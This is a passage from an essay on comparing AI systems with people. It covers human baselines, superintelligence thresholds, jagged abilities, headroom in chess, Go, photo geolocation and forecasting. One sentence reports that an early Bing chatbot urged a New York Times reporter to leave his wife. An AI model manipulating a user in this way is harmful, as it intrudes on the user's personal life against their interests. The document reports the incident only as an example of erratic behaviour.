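The one-axis and four-axis versions lead to different conclusions about how models compare with the best people in science and mathematics. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, is a good example.

In the one-axis version, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab named FrontierMath as one of its two hardest benchmarks and said that elite individual performance was still out of reach. In the four-axis version, the best models were above every human group on the axis that includes FrontierMath by the end of August 2026, with a probability of 85% to 95%.

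Neither version includes a top performer's score on FrontierMath. The human score in both is 35%. About 40 strong undergraduates and experts, working in teams, reached it by pooling all the teams' answers after four and a half hours with internet access. So the lab had to use other tests and its own assumptions to estimate how the best mathematicians would compare.

If the four-axis version is right, models had passed top performers on questions of this kind more than a year before the forecast date of October 2027. The forecast was for an average over many technical subjects, and it could still turn out right. Tests also have a ceiling, so a model that solved nearly everything on a test would get about the same score whether it was slightly or vastly better than the test requires.

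### What would make a comparison fair

Most of these difficulties come from the human scores. In a 2025 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kevin Wei and colleagues argued that existing human baselines (scores that people get on the tests used for AI) were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI. In the lab's own list, for example, the human score for one visual test comes from three volunteers, and for another test from nine. On one set of mathematics problems, the score for skilled generalists comes from a single computer science student who did not especially like mathematics.

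*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a stricter procedure. People and machines should get the same instructions, answer in the same format and have the same tools. The people should be a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Researchers would then report the percentage of these adults that the AI outperforms at each of ten mental abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social understanding.

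A sample like this gives a good estimate of average performance but is unlikely to include the best performers. The chance that a random sample of n people includes at least one from the top 1% is 1 − 0.99^n. Another of the lab's visual tests had 16 participants, which gives a 15% chance. A 95% chance requires about 300 people, and finding anyone of Olympiad standard would require far more. Burnell and colleagues accept that even a very representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability.

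Incentives and time also affect human scores. Someone earning a few dollars for an hour of multiple-choice questions has little reason to think hard about the last one. The five people who tried ImageNet had no time limit and stopped when they lost patience. The right amount of time depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer deciding whether to give a task to a person or a machine can reasonably let each take as long as it normally would and compare the costs. If a psychologist wants to know whether a machine can reason as well as a person, a test with a strict time limit may mostly measure speed.

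In "Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons" (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone drew a more general distinction between performance, which is what someone does on a particular test, and competence, which is what they can do under the right conditions. A person who fails an eye test in the dark may have perfect sight. Firestone recommended giving machines some human limits, giving people some machine limits, and sometimes giving each a different version of a task so that both can show what they know.

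AlphaStar is an example of the first problem. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, largely agrees with critics that it won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human. If so, its victories were weak evidence of skill at strategy. Language models have sometimes had the opposite problem. People see ARC-AGI puzzles as coloured grids, but researchers have often given them to models as lists of numbers, and many people would do badly at that version too.

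People may also have abilities that they can't use. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it does a couple of sums a second. Human brains may be similarly limited in chess and arithmetic, since they evolved for other things. This would help to explain why the human range in chess is so wide, if strong players have found a way to use more of their brains' underlying power. It doesn't explain the wide range in driving, which is much closer to what brains evolved to do. When Alexander was writing, self-driving cars had already spent years between the level of the worst human drivers and that of the best.

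An existence proof requires only competence, so one success under ideal conditions is enough. Forecasts about jobs and the economy depend on performance, including when conditions are poor or instructions are unclear.

### Superintelligence as a multiple of the human gap

The human range can also serve to define what lies above it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group that wrote AI 2027, defines superintelligence by the gap between the best humans and the median professional. A superintelligence must be ahead of the best humans by twice that gap, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In symbols, if M is the ability of the median professional and B that of the best human, the threshold is

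S = B + 2 · (B − M)

The group defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" in the same way, by comparing it with the best and the median researcher at a leading AI company. This is much better than saying that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to beetles, because people can observe the gap between the best and the median researcher, and it gives forecasters a definite target.

But the formula assumes that a gap of a given size means the same thing everywhere on the scale. That is true of lengths but usually not of test scores. *General capability*, a forum post about measuring AI progress, points out that going from an IQ of 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The points on Epoch AI's index likewise depend on the assumptions of the model that produced them. Some philosophers doubt that a single scale of intelligence makes sense at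 all, as in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*.

The lab's one-axis scale shows how much this matters. If domain experts stand in for the median professional, M is 2.54 and B is 4.53, so the threshold is 4.53 + 2 × 1.99, or 8.51. Models that gained 0.82 points a year from October 2027 would reach it in the summer of 2032. If we replace every score x with e^x, every person, group and model stays in the same order, but M becomes 12.7, B becomes 92.8 and the threshold becomes 253, which is only 5.53 on the original scale. The same models would reach that threshold around the start of 2029. We have no evidence that one of these scales is more correct than the other.

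The definition also depends on how much people have trained at a task. The best human at labelling photographs is not far ahead of an ordinary one, because nobody trains for it, so a machine that matches ordinary people could pass the threshold with a modest improvement. If Yudkowsky is right that the human range is tiny, a machine only slightly more intelligent than Einstein would count as superintelligent under this definition, which is surely not what he has in mind.

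On other tasks the threshold may be impossible to reach. If the median professional scores 60% on a test and the best human scores 90%, a superintelligence would have to score 150%. In chess, professional players start at a rating of about 2200 and the human record is 2882, so the threshold is 4246. The best program on the list that AI Impacts consulted in 2020 had a rating of 3558. No human had a realistic chance of beating it, but it was still well short of superintelligent at chess by this definition.

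## Systems that are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others

To say how far a machine's abilities are above or below people's, we have to measure both on the same scale. This is hardest for machines that are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, which the philosopher Susan Schneider calls savant systems. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she counts chatbots built on language models among them. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds and draw on much of the internet. They also make up facts, tell people what they want to hear, and occasionally behave erratically. In February 2023, for example, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife.

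Schneider doubts that anyone will ever build what she calls "strict AGI", a system that behaves just like a normal human on cognitive tasks. If developers fixed every weakness of a chatbot, it would still read and write far faster than any person. They would have to make it worse on purpose to make it pass for human, and they seem to have little reason to do that. So AI could overtake people in most or even all respects without ever resembling a person. This matters because the usual view is that developers will first build an AGI, which will then improve itself until it becomes a superintelligence, and many people who hold this view mean strict AGI. Anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a sign that superintelligence is near could fail to notice it coming.

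The warning has less force if an AGI only has to be at least as good as humans, because that requirement sets no upper limit on any of its abilities. But some abilities may still arrive before others. For example, a machine that could not load a dishwasher but could break into almost any computer would matter a great deal.

### The case against a single scale

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel agree with Schneider and go further. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* they argue that no scale of intelligence could settle whether such a machine is above or below us. Their argument goes roughly like this:

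1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
2. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
3. Nobody has a non-arbitrary way to sort these into types, or to decide how much each type should count.
4. Different ways of sorting and weighting them, all about equally reasonable, can put the same two systems in a different order.
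5. So a single scale of intelligence is at best a convention.

Suppose a machine scores 95 at mathematics and 20 at housework, while a person scores 40 and 80. If the two subjects have equal weight, the person averages 60 and the machine 57.5. Now suppose someone divides mathematics into algebra and geometry, with the same scores in each, and weights all three subjects equally. The machine then averages 70 and the person about 53, although neither's abilities have changed.

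Premise 3 is the easiest to attack, since people have proposed principled weights. The Legg-Hutter score gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can generate. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that a suitable choice of language can put almost any strategy near the top. Another option is to weight tasks by what people pay for them. That makes sense in economics, but a task's weight then falls when machines make it cheaper, so arithmetic would have counted for less of intelligence as calculators improved.

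Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't, a measure they admit is centred on humans. An intelligence can be familiar outwardly, by acting as we would, or inwardly, by using the same mechanisms. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, checks only for outward familiarity. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, and AI is stranger than either, because it did not evolve and has no body to feed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect strange intelligences to combine superhuman performance with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within a single subject.

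### Does a general factor rescue the scale?

The choice of weights would matter much less if abilities always went together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common the general factor, or g. It typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for a similar factor in AI by treating language models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. Nineteen models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores.

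Some of this is simply progress, since newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything. Krakauer therefore compared each model with the scores one would expect from its release date, and a single factor still accounted for 77%. We can roughly check this figure. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the largest factor accounts for

(1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

of the variation. With five tests and the average correlation of 0.71 that remained, this comes to 77%. Larger samples give similar results. A study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews, found a general factor that accounted for 65.6%.

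So if one language model is better than another at mathematics, it is probably also better at programming. We can infer very little from this about how models compare with people, because correlations don't depend on average scores. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 at mathematics, and 2, 4 and 6 at folding shirts. The two skills are perfectly correlated, and we can rank the models without deciding how much weight to give each skill. But we would need those weights to rank any of the models against a person who scores 30 at mathematics and 98 at folding shirts.

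All five benchmarks also consist of questions with written answers, so a factor derived from them mostly describes how well models do on exams. Even exam performance may not reflect a single ability, since models learn from much the same text, which could make their scores rise together. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) divides what other researchers call "reasoning" or "language understanding" into several skills that behave differently.

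Krakauer thinks the general factor is already breaking up. On four of the benchmarks, its share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. The later group contains only four models, though. Krakauer also reports that after removing the general factor, most pairs of benchmarks had negative correlations, and takes this as a sign of specialisation, but the average of −0.24 is mostly an artefact. When five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, removing it leaves each model with five numbers that add to about zero, so the average correlation will be close to −1/4 whatever the models are like. The pattern of individual correlations is more informative, and suggests that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate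 skills.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor across ten benchmarks in 156 models, and then gave some recent models three tests that psychologists use on patients. In one of them, the player opens boxes to look for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. The eleven people who took it mostly had trouble remembering what they had seen. They scored 0.90 out of 1 on average, or 0.98 if they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had this record but had trouble using the information in front of them, and several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5 went from 0.63 with pictures alone to 0.99 when the same information was also given in words.

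### A system that is better at everything

A machine that beat people at every task would be more intelligent than people on any scale that gives every task a positive weight. "More intelligent than humans" can therefore be meaningful even without a single scale of intelligence. The argument against a single scale shows only that some pairs of minds can't be ranked, and that even when two minds can be, the size of the gap between them depends on the weights.

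Superintelligence only has to beat humans at nearly all tasks, so in principle the weight given to each task could still decide which is better overall. In practice, the weights would have to be rather strange to put humans ahead. If a machine scores 30 points higher than people on 99 tasks and 50 points lower on one, people have the higher weighted average only if that one task gets more than 37.5% of the total weight. Few people would give that much weight to a single task such as making people laugh.

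Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a machine like this is much less likely than one with a mixture of superhuman strengths and real deficits, because people will probably remain better at something as long as machines and brains have different architectures. The difference in architecture is a good reason to expect machines to have uneven abilities, but a weaker reason to expect them to be worse than people at some tasks, since a system can be slightly better than people at one thing and vastly better at another.

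### People are specialists too

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, object to using humans as the standard of generality. They argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that people seem general to themselves because they can't see their own blind spots. They say Magnus Carlsen, for example, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

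Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

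This is true, but it is also true of every other physical system. With just ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^1024 (about 10^308) different rules for giving a yes-or-no answer, and nearly all of them are patternless tables that nobody would want to learn. No physical system could handle more than a tiny fraction of such problems, so humans and octopuses both fail this standard. Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence: a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps where humans are incapable. They would judge it by how quickly it learns new tasks. That is easier to measure than performance at everything, but the weighting problem remains, because somebody still has to decide which tasks are important.

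*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) gives better evidence of human specialisation. Neurologists do badly at diagnosing heart cases. Radiologists, who search images for a living, are no better than other people at finding Wally (Waldo in the US) in a crowded picture. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, expert players found it harder to adapt than novices did. Kilov concludes that human expertise is a large collection of narrow skills, and that an AGI could reasonably be an "archipelago of experts" with few connections between them.

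The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sees more of a contrast between people and machines. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans, but not in AI. For example, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, because the small ones still count. All the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions. Those models are old now, but the example shows why Mitchell distrusts tests designed for people. A child who can do the original sum can usually do the version with small kiwis, so examiners seldom need to test both.

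Kilov and Mitchell can both be right. Human experts excel in narrow areas, but they also have basic abilities that nearly all adults share. The neurologist who misreads a heart trace can still find the way to the canteen, hold a conversation and notice that a meal is cold. A machine can excel in an equally narrow area without any of these abilities, so we can't infer from its skill there what else it can do.

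### Putting a number on jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven a system is. They work at Google DeepMind. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the human average, and divide by the human standard deviation. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person. They cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one freakish result can't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the model's z-scores:

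J = √( (1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the z-scores. J is 0 if a system is two standard deviations better than people at every task, or two standard deviations worse at every task. People are uneven too, but a model that is uneven in the same way counts as smooth.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests: AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles.

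| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or 1.50. Google's next model did better on both tests but improved much more on the puzzles, so its J was lower, at 0.91.

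Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, but it shows some problems with the index. The maximum AIME score is 15, so z can't exceed 2.50 there, and it can't exceed 1.57 on the puzzles. J therefore approaches 0.47 as a model nears full marks on both, whether or not its underlying abilities have become more even. Because z is also capped at 3, a system 12 standard deviations above people at one task and 3 above them at another gets the same z for both and looks perfectly even. The two human averages also come from very different groups. Students qualify for AIME by doing well in an earlier competition, while the puzzle scores come from ordinary adults, so compared with the general public, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more uneven than the index suggests.

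### How uneven AI is now

AI systems are now extremely good at their strongest tasks. In November 2026 AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread out. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a model that scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problems and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

Models do less well with robots. The robotics company XDOF tests them on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. According to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time. Most adults could presumably do nearly all of these tasks with their own hands, though they might do much worse if they controlled the robot through the same software.

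AI systems also do poorly at some tasks closer to mathematics. R&D World describes a test in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 to do research. They reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced complete papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' comments, and their papers received "reject" and "strong reject" scores. This suggests that the agents are weak at choosing what to try when, unlike in much of mathematics, they have no quick way to check an answer.

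The gap in robotics is narrowing quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, tracks the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. The share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and to 43% in the next three months. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. But robots are still slow, and most of the tasks that use real robots remain unsolved.

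XDOF's tests show the same trend. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41.2%, up from the 19.6% that 量子位 reports for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model was the first to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt. Models had failed the T-shirt task in all 143 earlier attempts.

These results show AI getting closer to the human level at the tasks it does worst. They don't show that it is becoming less uneven overall, because it has also been improving at the tasks it does best, and a test on which models already score 98% can't measure how fast. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but say it may be temporary, since a sufficiently advanced system might learn whatever it was still bad at.

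### Where the likeness to savants fails

A savant's strengths and weaknesses are fairly stable. Kim Peek still needed help to dress as an adult, and nobody could have given him Stephen Wiltshire's ability to draw. An AI's weaknesses can change from one release to the next, as they did in the T-shirt example, because developers can change the training data, build a larger model or train on the tasks the current model fails.

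A model's performance on a task can also depend heavily on the software used to run it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with software that let it carry forward only its own written notes. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored as much as 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of the levels.

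How well a model controls a robot depends in the same way on how the two are connected. In tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. It is hard to say whether a model that needs such a controller is bad at robotics, because people also leave most of the details of walking to parts of the nervous system they know nothing about.

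A typical savant has one or two outstanding skills and difficulties with much of daily life, whereas a current language model is good at many subjects and has weaknesses scattered among them. The word "savant" is useful for conveying that brilliance and incompetence can go together, but misleading if readers take it to mean that the incompetence is permanent. However, developers mostly fix weaknesses that somebody has measured, so those nobody has looked for may last much longer.

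### What one success or one mistake can show

Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring from one superhuman skill that a machine is powerful in general, even when that skill is doing well on an IQ test. We can use an IQ score to predict other things about a person because psychologists have measured how people's abilities correlate, and for machines someone has to measure this again. Where researchers have done so, a modest inference is reasonable, such as from a language model's skill at mathematics to its skill at programming. The inference doesn't extend to handling knots. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on some of the hardest mathematics problems anyone has put in a benchmark, but failed four times out of five when it worked on knots with XDOF's robot.

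The opposite error is to infer from one silly mistake that a machine is weak in general. Researchers can make an image classifier call a strawberry a toy poodle by altering the photograph too slightly for a human to notice. Some critics took such mistakes as proof that these systems had learned nothing real about the objects in the pictures, but optical illusions also fool people with normal eyesight.

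One blind spot can reveal little about a system's overall ability. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat one of the strongest Go programs in 14 games out of 15. Using a trick that another program had discovered, he slowly surrounded a large group of stones while playing elsewhere as a distraction. A decent club player would have noticed the threat. The program was very vulnerable to opponents who knew the trick, but against everyone else it still played much better than the best professionals.

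## How far above the best humans machines have gone

A program that beats every professional at Go could be slightly or vastly better than they are, and we can't tell which from its victories alone. How far ahead it could get depends on the headroom, which is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance.

Noughts and crosses leaves no room to surpass the best humans, because any careful child can play it perfectly and even a superintelligence could only draw against them. Draughts leaves very little room. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues, who had built Chinook, proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, the champion who withdrew from his match against Chinook, lost fewer than ten games in more than 40 years. A perfect player would have avoided only those few losses, though it might also have won some of the games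 he drew.

In most games nobody knows what perfect play looks like, and a machine can beat the champion easily without being much closer to it. Suppose the champion makes a losing mistake on 1% of moves and a machine on 0.1%. If each makes 40 moves in a game, the champion will play 67% of games without such a mistake and the machine 96%. If a player loses only when they make a losing mistake and their opponent doesn't, the machine will win 32% of games and lose less than 3%. It would look completely dominant because of a difference of 0.9 percentage points in how often the two make losing mistakes.

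### Ratings and handicaps in chess

Chess players measure their strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The score that player A should expect against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882, and the best program on AI Impacts' 2020 list had 3558, a gap of 676 points. Since 10^(676/400) is about 49, Carlsen's expected score would be 1/50, or 2%. Over 100 games he could hope for about four draws.

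This shows how one-sided the contest would be, but it doesn't measure the headroom, because nobody knows what rating a perfect player would have. Programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, so a gap of 676 points between a person and a program may not mean the same as it would between two people. Draws also compress the scale near the top. If a perfect player beat a program in one game out of ten and drew the rest, it would score 55%, which corresponds to a gap of only 35 points.

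Chess handicaps, in which the stronger side starts without some of its pieces, give a better idea of the distance. Players usually count a knight as worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen eight or nine. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* uses handicaps to estimate how far the best humans are from perfect play. When machines first beat the world champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put humans back in front. It now takes about 2.4 pawns. Machines have been somewhat slower to gain the third pawn than the first two, but Alexander thinks it is too early to say that progress is levelling off.

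Individual matches fit this fairly well.

| Year | Program | Grandmaster | Handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Rybka | Jaan Ehlvest | one pawn | Rybka won 5½–2½ |
| 2016 | Komodo | Hikaru Nakamura | a different small handicap in each game | Komodo won 2½–1½ |
| 2020 | Komodo | David Smerdon | a knight | Smerdon won 5–1 |

Since 2024, however, the volunteers behind another program, Leela Chess Zero, have released versions trained to play without a piece. In games lasting a few minutes, the version without a knight has beaten many grandmasters, and the version without a queen regularly beats good club players.

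These special versions have learned to keep the game complicated, because people make more mistakes in complicated positions. They are no closer to perfect play than the ordinary program, which chooses its moves as if its opponent will play as well as it does. When the ordinary program starts a knight down, it rates every move as losing, so it has little basis for choosing a complicated position over a simple one. The size of the handicap a program can overcome therefore depends partly on how well it plays and partly on how well it exploits human weaknesses. A grandmaster has fewer of those weaknesses with two hours to think than with three minutes.

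There is probably a limit to the handicap that any player could overcome. A strong human with an extra queen can keep exchanging pieces until almost nothing but the queen is left. Alexander consulted an AI model, Anthropic's Fable, which estimated that perfect play would be worth three to five pawns against grandmasters and could never make up for a missing queen. He couldn't follow its explanation, but says he knows nothing about chess.

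### Go

A handicap in Go gives the weaker player extra stones at the start. Before machines became strong, professionals often guessed that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and beat him.

The program that beat Lee Sedol was still far from the limit of how well Go can be played. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself, and after three days it beat the earlier program by 100 games to 0.

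Yet even much stronger programs are far from perfect, since a perfect player would never fall for Kellin Pelrine's trick. The developers of the program he beat later trained it to resist this, but researchers found new versions of the trick that still beat it most of the time. The program could still have improved a lot in these unusual positions, and so probably could people who had never seen such attacks.

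### Rocks in Nepal

Working out where someone took a photograph is a much less well-defined skill than playing chess. In 2023 Lukas Haas, Michal Skreta and colleagues at Stanford built PIGEON, a system trained to do this on several hundred thousand Street View images. It named the right country about 92% of the time and guessed within 25 kilometres of the correct location about 40% of the time. It also beat Trevor Rainbolt in all six GeoGuessr games they played.

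In spring 2025 people noticed that OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, seemed to be just as good as PIGEON, a specialist. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3 a picture of a beach showing little but sand, waves and a kite, and it named the right beach, in Monterey, California. Some commenters suspected cheating, and Alexander ran his own test. He published it on Astral Codex Ten alongside his account of the dispute over chimps and helicopters, and wrote that this was the first time he had felt like the chimp.

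He took the first picture from Street View and the rest from his own old photographs, which were not online. He pasted screenshots into a drawing program and saved them again to remove any hidden location data, and flipped them left to right to make them harder to match with other images. Only one was from within a thousand miles of where he was living. He used Piper's long prompt, which told the model to list what it could see, keep several possibilities open and try to disprove its leading guess.

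| Picture | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| a flat, empty plain | the border of Texas and New Mexico | the right region, but about 110 miles off when asked for a point |
| rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | near Gorak Shep, Nepal | near Gorak Shep, to within 8 km |
| a student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University |
| a close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | the Pacific Northwest |
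| a close-up of brown water | the Mekong in Thailand | the Ganges |
| the house that the lawn belonged to | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The Nepal guess is astonishing, though slightly less so because Gorak Shep is on the main trekking route to Everest. There must be many photographs of its rocks online, and the flag was a clue that the place was notable. A suburban house in Michigan looks much like thousands of others. When Alexander looked up the street in Minnesota that the model had guessed, he found it uncannily similar to his old neighbourhood.

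The misses suggest where the limit might be. No amount of intelligence can locate a picture that doesn't contain enough information, and a few blades of grass may contain very little. But people can easily underestimate how much information a picture contains. o3 ranked the Mekong only fourth among its guesses for the brown water, partly because dams have recently made parts of the river clearer. When Alexander added that the picture was from 2008, o3 ranked the Mekong first, though it chose a stretch more than a thousand miles from the right one.

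It is still disputed whether o3 was better than all humans at GeoGuessr or only among the best. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes Sam Patterson, a highly ranked player who narrowly lost to o3 over five rounds. The model got every country right and was twice within a few hundred metres. Patterson put false GPS coordinates in the image files, and o3 ignored them. Web searches probably helped it in one round. After about 20 rounds, he judged it to be at his own level or better, though much slower. He then let other people try the same pictures, and a few beat o3's score.

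Alexander replied that Patterson had not used Piper's instructions and that Patterson's pictures were too easy. About half of them had place names on signs, and Alexander, with no training, often guessed within 50 miles. The objection about easy pictures is a good one, because the game's scoring makes it hard to tell excellent players apart on them. A perfect guess on the world map earns 5,000 points, and a guess 10 kilometres away still earns about 4,970. Alexander doubts that any human could have placed his own rocks, but he doesn't report asking a top player to try.

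He was slightly reassured that o3 seemed to use clues that people can understand, such as plants, the colour of the sky and types of rock. This is weak evidence, because a model's explanation of how it reached an answer is not always accurate, but o3's misses support the same conclusion. It looked like an expert who had seen far more photographs than anyone else, rather than like a helicopter, though o3 is now several generations old.

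### Could a machine predict much better than people?

Forecasting is a better test of headroom than photo location, because it matters more and people disagree about whether any headroom is left. Much of the evidence comes from superforecasters, the people who did best in the forecasting contests that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began running in 2011.

Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, argues from research on human experts that machines could do substantially better. The argument goes roughly like this:

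1. Experts predict well because they have learned which clues matter, and because they can simulate in their heads what will happen next.
2. These simulations are small. People usually manage about three causes and six steps, probably because of the limits of working memory.
3. People who weigh up more possibilities predict better, as superforecasters do.
4. A machine could weigh up far more possibilities, investigate several at once, and correct its simulation when a prediction failed.
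5. So a machine could predict substantially better than the best people.

The evidence for step 3 comes from Brier scores, which measure the error in a forecast. If someone gives a probability of p to an event and it happens, the score is 2(1 − p)², so a perfect forecast scores 0 and always guessing 50% scores 0.5. After the first year of Tetlock's project, superforecasters had a score of 0.25 and the other participants 0.37, the same as if they had always given 65% and 57% to what ended up happening. In the second year the superforecasters reached 0.07, which corresponds to 81%. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

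Some of this gap has other explanations. Tetlock picked the superforecasters for their good results in the first year, so luck helped some of them then. By the second year they were working in teams, on different questions. Sotala also says that they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than other people, since some spent only a few hours a day on many questions. He takes this as a promising sign for machines, because large gains may not require enormous simulations. But it also makes it less clear that superforecasters did better because they considered more factors.

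The main counter-argument is that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the initial measurements keep growing. If they double every D days, start at size ε and make a forecast useless at size L, the forecast remains useful for

T = D · log₂(L / ε)

days. With D = 2, measurements ten times as precise add only 6.6 days, and measurements a hundred times as precise add 13.3. If human affairs behave like this, even a superintelligence would soon be guessing. Tetlock found that the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance at three to five years.

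Sotala accepts that there are limits but replies that their existence doesn't show that humans are near them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think humans are near the limit in forecasting. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections, because they think most of the remaining error is unavoidable. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander quotes this prediction and calls it a great test case, because if machines do go far beyond people at forecasting, they may also do so at other skills where people assumed humans were near the limit.

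Some data seem to support Kapoor and Narayanan. A 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues compared prediction markets, where people bet on future events, with simple statistical models. The markets' errors were only 3% smaller than the models' for American football games and 6% smaller for film box-office takings.

Alexander thinks these percentages are misleading. For football, switching from the simple model to the market improved predictions half as much as telling an even simpler model how good the two teams were. Sports leagues also make games hard to predict by using salary caps and drafts to keep teams equal, because few people would watch a contest whose winner was obvious. Geopolitics has no such rules, and on the forecasting site Metaculus, professional forecasters improve on guessing 50% every time by about three times as much as the markets did for sports. Overall, Alexander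 gives a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

### Three guesses at the ceiling

To put a number on the headroom, Alexander uses a scale based on results from Metaculus. These are some of the points on it:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| guessing 50% every time | −20 |
| average human | 0 |
| crowd of forecasters | 25 |
| best specialised AI in mid-2026 | 30 |
| professional human forecasters | 35 |
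| best human team | 40 to 50 |
| perfect foresight | 100 |

Nobody could reach 100, since some events are unpredictable even in principle. Alexander therefore looks for anchors, known cases from which to start a forecast. He asks how far AI would get if its advantage over the best humans were as large as some advantage we have already seen.

| AI's advantage over the best humans is as large as | Ceiling | AI's average forecast for events that happen, when the market is at 50% |
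|---|---|---|
| the markets' advantage over simple models in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| the best team's advantage over professional forecasters | 65 | 56% |
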